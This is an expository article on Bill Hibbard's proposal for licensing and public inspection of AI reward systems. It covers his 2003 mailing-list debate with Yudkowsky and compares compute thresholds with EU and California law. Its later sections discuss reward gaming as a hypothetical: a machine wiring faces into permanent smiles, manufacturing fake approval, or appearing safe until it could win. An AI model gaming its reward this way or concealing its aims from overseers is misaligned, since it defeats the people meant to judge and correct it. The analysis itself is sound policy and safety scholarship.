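# Mandatory public inspection and licensing of AI reward systems

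## The proposal and the dispute it belonged to

Mandatory public inspection and licensing of AI reward systems is a proposal to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by law. Developers of powerful learning machines would have to submit their designs to a public agency for examination by independent inspectors, and nobody could lawfully build or run such a machine without a licence. The inspectors would focus mainly on the reward, the signal that a learning machine is trained to increase. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, developed the idea in a series of texts between 2001 and 2008. His main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

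The two argued on public mailing lists in May 2003, when Hibbard thought the first intelligent machines were probably decades away. Much of their disagreement was about facts, including how fast machine intelligence would grow and what an official could learn by reading a design.

### Hibbard's texts

Hibbard came to the subject from scientific visualisation, where he was principal author of several open-source programs. His first publication on intelligent machines was a magazine column, Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), in which he called for regulations requiring that such machines "unconditionally love all humans". He did not propose an enforcement agency, inspections or a duty of disclosure there. The column summarised a book draft he had put online. In the version of 7 April 2001, Hibbard's *Götterdämmerung* (2001), the policy chapter is titled "Public Education and Control"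 and already includes a heading "Outlaws", along with headings for public control and public debate.

Hibbard's finished book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, came out in 2002 with two chapters on policy. Chapter 10 covers current public policy for information technology, and chapter 11, *Public Education and Control*, keeps the draft's title. In the abstract of chapter 11, Hibbard (2002) warned that nothing guarantees that machines will be designed for the happiness of all humans. He thought small groups might build them for their own interests unless the public "asserts control over intelligent machine design".

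The following year, on 9 May 2003, Hibbard called for "an agency to monitor AI development and enforce regulations" in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. When SIAI asked to see an enforceable regulation, he drafted one. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he considered how such a law could pass and added public research money and international treaties to the plan. In 2008 he published a journal article on how intelligent machines would upset the social contract and a workshop paper, *Open Source AI*, in favour of open designs.

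Hibbard's quarrel with SIAI did not last. According to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his list of his own writings, the institute gave him a prize for a safety paper in 2012 and made him a research associate the same month. But his opinion of the politics did not change. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an interview with Muehlhauser for the institute's website, he said that since his first paper he had thought the largest risks from AI were "political rather than technical".

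### What a reward does

Hibbard's proposal assumes that machines become intelligent through reinforcement learning. A machine acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour so that the number tends to rise. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Hibbard gave the example of a program by the company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games. The program was given no information about the games in advance except that the goal was a high score. It learned to estimate the score it could expect from each possible move on each screen.

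A made-up case with small numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose the game is one of bat and ball, and on a certain screen the program expects 5 points from moving right and 2 from moving left. It moves right, misses the ball and scores nothing. A simple learning rule shifts the estimate halfway towards the result:

5 + ½ × (0 − 5) = 2.5

The estimate for moving right is still higher than the estimate for moving left, so the program moves right again, misses again, and the estimate drops to 1.25. The next time this screen comes up, the program moves left, although nobody wrote an instruction to do so. If the programmer had awarded points for missed balls, the same rule working on the same screens would have produced a program that was very good at missing.

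Real cases are harder, mainly because results arrive late. The bat may miss the ball because of a move made two seconds earlier, and the machine has to work out which of its actions earned the score. This is called the credit assignment problem. In the 2005 essay, Hibbard described a mind as a set of interacting learning processes, each with five parts: a reward, inputs, outputs, an algorithm for learning behaviour, and a discount rate that sets how much less a distant reward counts than an immediate one. The learning algorithm includes a simulation model of the world, which the machine uses to trace causes to effects. The division matters for a regulator because a person chooses the reward and can write it down before training starts, while the machine's behaviour and much of its world model come from experience and keep changing.

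Hibbard's case for regulating the reward begins with his objection to the alternative of giving the machine rules of conduct, as Isaac Asimov did in fiction with his laws of robotics. In the 2001 column Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and need a judge to apply them, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". His 2002 conference paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, compares such laws to the fixed, hand-written rules of an expert system, an older kind of AI program, and says flatly that they will not work. Hibbard wanted designers to work instead on the values that reinforce learning, and the value he chose was human happiness.

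The other half of the case concerns what outsiders can know about an AI. On the SL4 mailing list, whose members discussed the coming of superhuman intelligence, an objector had said that nobody could trust an AI without knowing what it was thinking. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Hibbard agreed that there is no way to trace or predict an AI's detailed thoughts. But he wrote that people can still make the general prediction that it "will try to satisfy its reinforcement values", and so its safety depends primarily on those values. For example, a spectator cannot predict what the game player will do on a new screen, but can predict that it will try to score points.

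The scheme depends mostly on that prediction, which holds only if the goal the machine pursues after training matches the reward its designers wrote. Hibbard treated the match as nearly automatic, adding only, in brackets, that the learning and simulation algorithms "also need to be accurate". The scheme also works only if every dangerous machine has a reward to inspect. When people objected that some designs have none, Hibbard replied that reinforcement learning is the essence of intelligence and that other designs are optimisations of it. Yudkowsky thought that reinforcement instead emerges from a more basic kind of reasoning about probabilities.

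### Who would choose the reward

If the reward determines what a machine pursues, it matters who writes it. Hibbard argued in the 2003 critique that it would be the corporations and governments that owned the largest machines, not the researchers. Corporations would build in the pursuit of profit, and governments the pursuit of political and military power. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, while individual researchers had five-thousand-dollar ones. He knew that many researchers wanted their work to serve everybody, but he thought this would make little difference, since wealthy organisations would get their ideas anyway through open publication, employment or sale. Governments might also seize the research, as he said they had done with work on cryptography in the 1970s.

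Hibbard feared those machines' influence over people more than their physical force. He thought the dangerous AIs would be those able to keep up close personal relations with huge numbers of people at once. In another magazine column, *Should Standard Oil Own the Roads?* (2003), he argued that human brains differ little in power. The highest IQ on record is about twice the average, while the largest trucks and computers are thousands of times larger than the average ones. He expected machine minds to vary as widely as trucks do, so whoever set the aims of the largest would decide whether the world moved towards more democracy or back to rule by a few.

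Hibbard's remedy was a mass movement. In the 2005 essay he observed that democracies follow the popular will on issues the public cares about, while lobbyists usually decide the rest. He argued that a law on machine rewards would threaten rich interests, so without organised public pressure it would either fail or be shaped to suit them. This is why the title of his policy chapter includes "public education" as well as "control".

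He modelled the law on ordinary safety regulation. In 2001 he pointed out that people like the rules on cars and household chemicals because they make the products serve them better. By 2005 he was also citing the movements to control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and by 2015 he was comparing his proposal to gun law. He told Muehlhauser that Americans need a licence for automatic weapons and explosives, and that it would be absurd to license those while leaving the development of above-human-level AI unregulated.

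These comparisons are good evidence that voters will accept safety law, but weaker evidence that such law can prevent a first disaster, since a society can learn from car accidents. In the same interview, Hibbard said that no individual car carries all of humanity and that people have time to notice a slow harm such as pollution, whereas some AI failures might be difficult to address once the system is running. He concluded that AI deserves more effort in advance than cars did. It also follows that an inspector would have to judge an AI system correctly before it runs, without a record of earlier accidents to consult.

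### A ban, no rules, or regulation

On 26 May 2003, Hibbard gathered the mailing-list argument into one long message and wrote that a government could prohibit AI, allow it without regulation, or allow it with regulation.

Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned in *Wired* magazine in April 2000 about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, favoured prohibition. As Hibbard summarised him, Joy thought these technologies dangerous because their products can copy themselves and escape human control, and wanted society to give them up. Joy himself doubted that it would. Hibbard shared this doubt and took it as a reason not to try. He argued that democracies will not renounce a technology that promises wealth without work, and that it would be hard to say when to stop something that brings benefits at every step. He also thought enforcement looked hopeless, because general technical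 progress makes it ever easier to build a forbidden machine in secret.

The same progress would help people evade a licensing law, so Hibbard needed to explain why regulation would work better than a ban. He argued in 2005 that a society that develops advanced machines under regulation can use them to detect illegal ones, an option that a ban removes. This argument assumes that regulated projects develop such machines before illegal projects do.

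According to Hibbard, SIAI and most people on the SL4 list favored leaving AI unregulated. He called this policy politically impossible once the public had time to react. When machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, he argued, voters would no more tolerate unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. He also called the policy unsafe, and put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0". He did not derive that figure. It reflects his view that even well-meaning institutions would trade away some safety for "mildly selfish" reasons.

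That left regulation, which he called "the best choice among a set of bad alternatives". He thought rules would do harm in 2003, when there were many experiments and nothing near real intelligence. He wanted them to start to constrain research when some project achieved a breakthrough.

Few people argued for this middle course. The most visible besides Hibbard was James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In May 2006 Hibbard complained that the Singularity Summit, a public conference on advanced AI, should include someone who wanted to regulate AI without banning it. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006), part of a mailing-list discussion that month about whom to suggest, Hughes could add only one name to Hibbard's, that of the law professor Gary Marchant, who had written about global rules for genetics and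 nanotechnology. Hughes agreed that the regulatory approach had received "too little attention". He favored it partly because he expected calls for a complete ban and hoped that moderate rules would head them off.

Hughes spoke at the summit of September 2007, where he told an audience of enthusiasts that he might sound "a little bit like Darth Vader". He said that since society requires a licence to drive a car, it might also require one for an equally dangerous AI system, and that if only governments should own nuclear weapons, then perhaps only governments should own superintelligent machines above a certain level. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007), he also cited a working precedent, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which some forty countries restrict trade in certain software and supercomputers.

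Hughes and Hibbard were allies, but they proposed different kinds of licence. Hughes wanted minds, human or artificial, to qualify before they exercised dangerous powers, as drivers must before they drive, while Hibbard wanted officials to inspect AI reward systems. Hughes doubted that good design would be enough because motivations, he said, "can drift" and a machine might edit its own. If he was right, approving a reward at the start would guarantee less than Hibbard supposed.

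### The Singularity Institute's answer

SIAI had taken its position two years before Hibbard attacked it. On 18 April 2001, eleven days after the date on Hibbard's book draft, Yudkowsky announced a very long text on how to build an AI that is and stays benevolent (*"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, 2001). The institute later titled it *Creating Friendly AI*. Its table of contents marks the policies of regulation and relinquishment (Joy's ban) with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus sign.

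According to passages that Hibbard quoted in order to attack them, any rules that Congress adopted would probably be "completely unworkable". The passages also called rules unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problem of making AI friendly. Hibbard answered that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. Within a day, Yudkowsky replied in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that the same could be said of governments' intentions and competence. He added that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world and that the problem is "people doing it by accident."

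The remark contains most of Yudkowsky's case. He argues, roughly, that building an AI with the intended values is extremely hard and takes a deep understanding of minds and of morality. A person who has that understanding can give the AI values that fairly represent humanity as easily as any others, and will not want to do anything "so small and mean" as to make it serve a company's profits. A person without it will get an AI that does something nobody chose, whether the aim was profit or charity. On this view, Hibbard's conflict between the public and the owners never arises, and people fighting over an AI's values are "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

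Yudkowsky thought a law would not help incompetent developers either. He could imagine rules so simple that a developer with no real grasp of intelligence could follow them and be safe, but he could not write them, and he suspected that they might not exist. Any guidelines he could write would protect only researchers who understood enough to have written them themselves. He saw no chance of forcing friendly AI on a developer who opposed it.

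The inference from skill to good character is doubtful. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone capable of the work would misuse it, but he offered little other support for the claim. Even if he was right, Hibbard's point about ownership would stand, because an employer can overrule a scrupulous researcher. Yudkowsky replied that SIAI was a non-profit and that he was not for sale, but that addresses only one laboratory. The argument from accident is much stronger and does not depend on the claim about character. If developers cannot reliably build the machine they intend, a law that corrects their intentions leaves the main danger in place.

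In the same message Yudkowsky listed six assumptions about AI on which he thought Hibbard's politics depended. He rejected all of them. In paraphrase they are:

1. AIs are very powerful tools, which amplify the short-term goals of their users as any other technology does.
2. An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone has access to much the same theory and the same class of AI.
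3. No AI rapidly improves itself, each version designing a better one, and so there is no decisive "first" AI. AIs enter society a bit at a time while everyone's technology advances at about the same rate.
4. Anyone can make an AI that does anything. Giving it a morality is an easy problem, with reliable solutions that people can specify fully and understand.
5. Government workers can look at an AI design and tell what its morality does and whether it is safe.
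6. Some features of a design make a difference to society that officials can understand, and the public and the developers want them set differently. What the public gains by winning that conflict exceeds what it loses by overriding more competent people.

The list is an opponent's reconstruction of Hibbard's plan, and some of its requirements go beyond the plan itself. Hibbard never said that machine morality was easy, and part of his complaint against SIAI was that it had left the crucial terms undefined. He wrote on 26 May that the designers would bear the burden of satisfying the regulators, "as with any dangerous technology", so an official would not have to work out a stranger's design alone. The two men did disagree about the speed of progress, and both knew it.

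Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the same lists, thought this was the key to the exchange. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater intelligence, and a hard takeoff happens too fast for institutions to react. In a message Hibbard quoted, Goertzel traced the idea of a hard takeoff to the hope of a radical insight in AI design followed by a lucky run of self-improvement in one system. In a soft takeoff, true AI arrives gradually, leaving time for regulation and careful peer review to matter. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

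Hibbard argued that years or even decades would separate the first intelligent machines from the explosive stage, partly because hard technical problems would remain and partly because judgement comes from experience. People need decades to mature, and a greater mind might learn faster but have more to learn. Yudkowsky was concerned with AIs that "go FOOM", his term for a hard takeoff. If powerful organisations owned programs that had large social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves, and if officials could understand the variables in dispute, he "might indeed write it off as ordinary politics". Hibbard also conceded, in the 2005 essay, that if the interval before the explosion turned out to be very short, those who controlled the machines might control the world before an informed public could agree on a law.

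## Deciding which machines the law covers

On 26 May 2003, the day Hibbard set out the three policies, Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific regulation detailed enough to enforce. Hibbard also had to believe that a government's attempt to enforce it would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Yudkowsky said that "every single proponent of AI regulation" had so far failed this challenge.

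Hibbard took it up three days later in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, and he expected a real law to be much longer than his. This is his draft in paraphrase, together with the explanations he gave:

1. Any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second must start with human happiness as its only reward.
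2. A machine learns if its responses to inputs change over time.
3. The reward comes from a program that recognises happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Experts in human behaviour train that program.
4. N might be about 10^15, or a million billion.
5. Some "mundane" learning programs need more than N operations per second but are in no danger of becoming intelligent. Their owners can get exemptions case by case, and inspectors verify how they use the programs.
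6. Courts settle disputes, with lawyers for both sides and expert witnesses.

In the passages Hibbard quoted the next day, Yudkowsky criticised the reward but did not discuss which machines the rule would cover. He added that he did not want to pass regulations, but that if he did, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture altogether. Hibbard answered that this would make AI safe by eliminating intelligence. The question of scope got little attention, although an agency would have to settle it before inspecting anything.

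### What counts as learning

A spam filter that adjusts itself whenever a user marks a message as junk learns by Hibbard's definition, because it can block an advertisement that it let through the day before. On a home computer of 2003, the filter would have run far below N, and the law would not have covered it. A large email company running the same filter on faster machines would have needed an exemption.

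A traditional weather model solves fixed equations of physics and gives the same forecast whenever it receives the same measurements. Hibbard pointed out that most weather models do not learn and so would be exempt, however fast their computers were. Some newer forecasting programs are neural networks that train on decades of past weather. Although these are no more likely than traditional models to take over the world, the law would cover them, at least during training.

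Read literally, the definition also covers programs that nobody would call learners. For example, a bank's database answers the same question about a balance differently after every deposit. A judge could probably exclude such programs by asking whether they get better at something through experience.

A more serious gap is that Hibbard's law would cover the training of a large language model but usually not the finished product. Such a model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training adjusts the weights, and developers usually fix them before release. From then on, the same input leads to the same probabilities for each possible output, so by Hibbard's definition the model has stopped learning. Anybody could therefore run thousands of copies of a fixed model trained abroad or before the law took effect.

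A lawyer could argue the opposite, that a language model does learn, because it will often answer a question differently after the user has corrected it. This is true if "input" means only the latest message, but if it means the whole conversation, the correction is part of a new input and the model's response to any given input hasn't changed. Hibbard's draft does not settle which meaning applies, probably because he was picturing a single mind that learns while it acts, with no separate stage of training.

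The law can fix this fairly simply by covering systems that learned in the past as well as those still learning. California did this in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*California SB 53*, 2025), which defines a "frontier model" as one that a developer *trained* with more than a certain amount of computing power. A model therefore stays covered after its training ends.

### One chip now reaches N

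Hibbard wanted N high enough to leave ordinary computing alone, and low enough that no machine below it could be much more intelligent than a human. His figure of 10^15 operations per second was a guess based on the opinions of various experts. He linked to a photograph of the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, as an example of the kind of facility where machine intelligence would probably first appear. It performed 4 × 10^13 operations per second, so N was 25 times its speed and left plenty of room for the computers of the time. He thought the chip technology of the day would reach its limit at about 10^12 operations per second, so a machine at N would have needed about a thousand such chips.

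Chips became much faster than that. The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel, and its maker designed it for data centres. NVIDIA rates it at 1,979 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format that is common in AI training. This figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero, and the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) puts the rate without it at half as much:

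1,979 × 10^12 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.99 × 10^15

So a single NVIDIA chip, which draws at most 700 watts and is not the company's newest, roughly reaches the speed Hibbard chose as the threshold for superhuman machines.

Whether the H100 crosses the line depends on what counts as an "operation". The draft doesn't define the term, so a developer could argue for whichever definition suited its case. With the 64-bit numbers that scientists use for precise work, the chip performs between 34 and 67 trillion operations per second, depending on which of its circuits do the calculation. That is about the speed of the Earth Simulator. With 8-bit numbers and no sparsity, it performs nearly 2,000 trillion, or about twice N.

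With a threshold of 10^15, the rule would now apply to any computer with one such chip and some learning software, including machines in hospitals, banks and university departments. Hibbard's exemptions would have to exclude nearly all of them. Inspecting each case would have meant at most a few visits a year in 2003, but would probably overwhelm the agency today.

The test for an exemption is also hard to apply. To decide that a program is mundane, an official has to judge that it will not become intelligent, and N was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. Checking how the owner uses the program works well enough for a spam filter, but much less well for a language model, which can sort invoices one day and write malicious software the next. The European Union similarly lets developers above its own computing threshold contest their classification, but they have to show from the model's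 capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For a general-purpose system, capability is a better test than present use.

### Speed or total training

Hibbard could have answered most of this by raising N. A harder problem is that the draft measures a computer's speed in operations per second, while a trained system's abilities depend more on how much computing went into its training. Current laws therefore count the total operations used in training, regardless of speed.

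The two measures are far apart. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so a machine that runs at N for a whole year performs

10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^22 operations.

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and California's is 10^26. A chip running at 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach the EU's threshold. The times below assume that chips run at this speed without pause, though they are slower in practice.

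| Chips, each at 10^15 operations per second | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 317 years | 3,170 years |
| 1,000 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 12 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |

A thousand chips running for 116 days do the same work as 100,000 chips running for a little over a day. If the law covered only machines above a certain speed, a developer could avoid it by using a slower machine for longer. A threshold based on total computation prevents this, and it also exempts the owner of a fast computer who trains only small models on it.

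Developers can also estimate a total in advance. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, cites recitals in the EU's AI Act stating that developers should know before they finish a model that it will exceed the threshold, because training takes considerable planning. Knowing in advance would matter even more for a licence, which a developer needs before starting work.

But the total number of operations in a training run is harder for outsiders to check. An inspector can count the chips in a building, whereas the total comes largely from the developer's own records. It also leaves out computing after training, although a model may do better on a problem if it has more time to work on it. Hibbard's speed limit also applied to the machine in use.

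### The thresholds now in force

The EU AI Act's computing threshold survived the amendments of 2026. In the text as it stood on 27 July, the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Models with such capabilities are classed as having systemic risk, and their developers have extra duties. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases.

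California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so developers cannot get under the threshold by switching number formats. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

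These laws require disclosure and risk management, but none requires a developer to get the kind of licence Hibbard wanted. They do largely meet Yudkowsky's challenge on scope, because legislators have defined in a sentence or two which systems each law covers, and a developer can work out in advance whether it applies. This doesn't show that the rest of such a law would make anyone safer.

### What falling costs do to a threshold

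Hibbard saw that progress might make his threshold, N, obsolete. He listed several "wild cards". In one, an AI project called Novamente demonstrates human-level intelligence at 10^11 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of N, so the law would not apply to it. In another, a new technology such as quantum computing lets anyone with $100 million build devices that perform 10^30 operations per second. He had no rule for either case, and wrote that no plan could meet every contingency and that strategy would have to adapt.

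The first wild card now looks more like an extreme case of a steady trend than a freak event. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), David Roodman and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

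A legislature could hardly write an automatic schedule into law based on the falling price of running models, because cheaper chips and competition between companies also lower that price without reducing the operations needed for a given ability. If those operations did fall as fast as the price, a skill that took 10^15 operations per second would take 10^11 after about three and a half years, since 13^3.6 ≈ 10,000. The price decline also slows with time. Roodman and Bye put it at 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

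The computation needed for a given ability seems to be falling, though how fast is much less certain. In Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on one consumer GPU, the kind sold for gaming, trailed the most advanced models by a year or less. A limit on the speed of the machine that runs a model would therefore soon miss abilities that only the most advanced models had a year earlier. A limit on training is somewhat sturdier, since a developer may need an enormous computer to produce a model that later runs on a small one. But better methods can also reduce the computation needed for training. Suppose a worrying ability takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train this year, and the requirement halves every year. The EU's presumption, which applies above 10^25 operations, covers the first model with that ability. A model with the same ability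 needs exactly 10^25 operations next year, which puts it just outside the presumption, and half that the year after.

Cheaper hardware causes the opposite problem by bringing more and more harmless projects above a fixed number, as happened to N. Raising the number would exempt those projects but also more of the efficient, dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. No single number fixes both problems, so it matters who can change it and how quickly.

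The EU lets the Commission amend its thresholds as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. California's process is slower because lawmakers must make any changes themselves. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, the legislature replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

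A threshold in dollars also becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices, according to another California State Assembly analysis. If a training run cost $150 million and computing prices then halved, the same run would cost $75 million and fall below the threshold, although the resulting model would be just as capable.

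### Capability and size of developer

An alternative is to regulate what a system can do. The EU already does this in part, since its 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. The Commission could use this power to cover Hibbard's 10^11 machine, but someone would first have to notice the machine.

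Nobody can test a machine before it is built, so a developer cannot use a capability threshold to decide beforehand whether to apply for a licence. California's legislators evidently had this in mind when they told the Department of Technology what to consider in reviewing SB 53's definitions. The department must look for definitions that developers can apply before training begins, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Thresholds based on total computing power are simple and easy to apply before training, but only moderately easy for outsiders to verify. Capability thresholds are hard to apply before training.

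A threshold based on the developer's size easily passes all three tests, because last year's revenue is known and accountants can check it. California first added a revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and the threshold was $100 million in the version that the State Assembly analysed in July 2025. The idea fits Hibbard's fear of wealthy institutions, but revenue is a poor measure of wealth, let alone of danger. A new company may have billions from investors and almost nothing from customers. In another of Hibbard's wild cards, Saddam Hussein spends huge sums on a million PlayStation 2 consoles and a team of AI experts, and a revenue test would not stop him. California acknowledges in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law.

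A licensing scheme should probably use the total number of training operations to decide who must apply in advance, with a power to bring in any smaller system that turns out to be dangerous. The revenue test is better for deciding how much paperwork a small company can bear. California may be moving towards lighter rules for everyone and heavier ones for a few. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A state can perhaps set minimum standards for thousands of companies, but a licence would still need a threshold because the state could not place Hibbard's inspectors in all of them.

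## Writing the rule on what the machine is rewarded for

Hibbard's draft law allowed covered machines only one initial reward, human happiness. Developers would measure happiness with a classifier, a program that sorts new cases into categories. They would train it by supervised learning, using recordings that experts had labelled to show which people were happy. The classifier would then score people it had never seen, and that score would be the larger machine's reward.

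One objection on the mailing lists was that happiness is too specific to humans and that an AI should have universal altruism instead. Hibbard replied on 26 May 2003 that a machine can't understand such a phrase until it has learned language, and that it needs a reward before it can learn anything. He thought a program could detect happiness directly in sights and sounds, with the technology of the time or of the near future. He also had a democratic reason for choosing happiness, arguing in his 2002 conference paper that people are the best judges of their own interests, so a machine that learns from their happiness protects those interests best.

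The draft says "initial" because Hibbard expected the reward to develop. He wrote that a baby at first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and later connects those simple values to a rich understanding of her. He thought any truly intelligent machine would change in the same way, starting with simple signs of happiness and moving to a model of what makes people happy in the long run.

### Drugs and mannequins

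Durant Schoon, another participant in the discussion, doubted this two weeks before there was a draft. He warned Hibbard that a machine following such a rule literally might send tiny robots into people's brains to keep them blissful. He also asked why simple values should grow in the right way and for the right reasons. Hibbard answered that brain chemicals make people happy only for a short time, and that an intelligent machine would learn this.

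Yudkowsky made a similar objection to the draft itself on 29 May. He wrote that a euphoric drug would satisfy the rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He added that the machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. If so, a test before licensing would not reveal the problem.

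The next day Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was describing a crude stimulus-response loop that had nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent machine would have a model of the world in which happiness goes with a loving family, enough food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. As an example, he said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value for him, but it never tempted him to drug her or replace her with "a doll and a tape recording".

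This is a good answer to a drug that wears off. It works less well against the mannequins, because a machine uses its model of the world only to predict what will raise its score. If the classifier gives a mannequin's face a high score, a machine with a better model will discover that sooner. Hibbard presumably cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, but the draft would have rewarded the machine only for the equivalent of the sound.

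### Tanks and smiley faces

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2006, in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He quoted the happiness reward from Hibbard's 2001 column and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. He also told a story about the US Army, which he tells more fully in *Magical Categories*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He never found an original source for the story and says it may not be true. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs without a mistake, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers' tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

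Hibbard complained on 5 June that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, programs would recognise human expressions better than people do. Later that year, in *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario self-contradictory because it requires a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

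Yudkowsky answered Hibbard by distinguishing the ability to tell two images apart from the ability to categorize them correctly. Any program can tell a smiley from a face, because the two images contain different pixels, but it may still put both in the category "smile". Suppose the training examples include three smiling people, marked as positive, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as negative. Both "a smiling human" and "anything with an upturned mouth" fit these examples perfectly. Because no smiley appears among the examples, they do not determine which rule the program should learn, even if it runs on a larger computer.

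Many different rules can fit the same expert labels. An image of two pixels, each black or white, has four possible forms, and there are 16 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If experts label three of the forms, two of the 16 rules still fit, one that counts the fourth as a smile and one that doesn't. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 2^65,536 possible forms, so any realistic number of labels leaves an immense number of rules that fit. The learning method makes some of these rules more likely to be learned than others, and they may not be the ones the experts would choose.

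In his best reply, on 15 June, Hibbard wrote that people agree almost unanimously about what is human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. He has turned out to be largely right about recognition, since ordinary image programs can now tell a cartoon face from a real one. But Yudkowsky argued in *Magical Categories* that even a perfect smile classifier would lead a powerful machine to wire real faces into permanent smiles. A machine rewarded for people's agreement can manufacture that too, for example with tiny speakers that say "Yes! Good job!"

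He had also told Hibbard that nobody would correct such a mistake in time. A young machine cannot cover the galaxy with smileys, so it never receives a frown for doing so. Once it can, a few real frowns count for little against a vast number of artificial smiles.

### The revisions of 2004 and 2005

Hibbard also complained in 2006 that Yudkowsky had attacked an idea Hibbard no longer held. In the 2001 column, Hibbard had wanted developers to train the classifier once and then hard-wire the result. In 2004 he proposed two sets of learning processes running side by side. The first set would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, and the second would learn how to act, with the happiness that the first set recognised as its reward.

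Hibbard's 2005 essay also changed the definition of happiness. He now wanted machines to value long-term life satisfaction, with discount rates that gave heavy weight to the future. He cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's paradox that people who chase immediate pleasure do not find happiness. He also wanted machines to keep relearning what counts as a human being, because technology would create new ways to modify people. On the "smiling dolls", he thought it absurd to suppose that humans would recognise humans better than superintelligent machines could.

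The essay also dealt with how to combine many people's happiness. Hibbard had warned in 2001 that a machine which maximises average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose three people score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If the unhappy one dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 0.85. Hibbard proposed continuing to count the dead at the lowest possible value. If that value is 0, the average falls to about 0.57 and the machine gains nothing. Among the living, he wanted machines to help the least happy first. He was following the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people who didn't know their own place in society would choose to protect the worst off.

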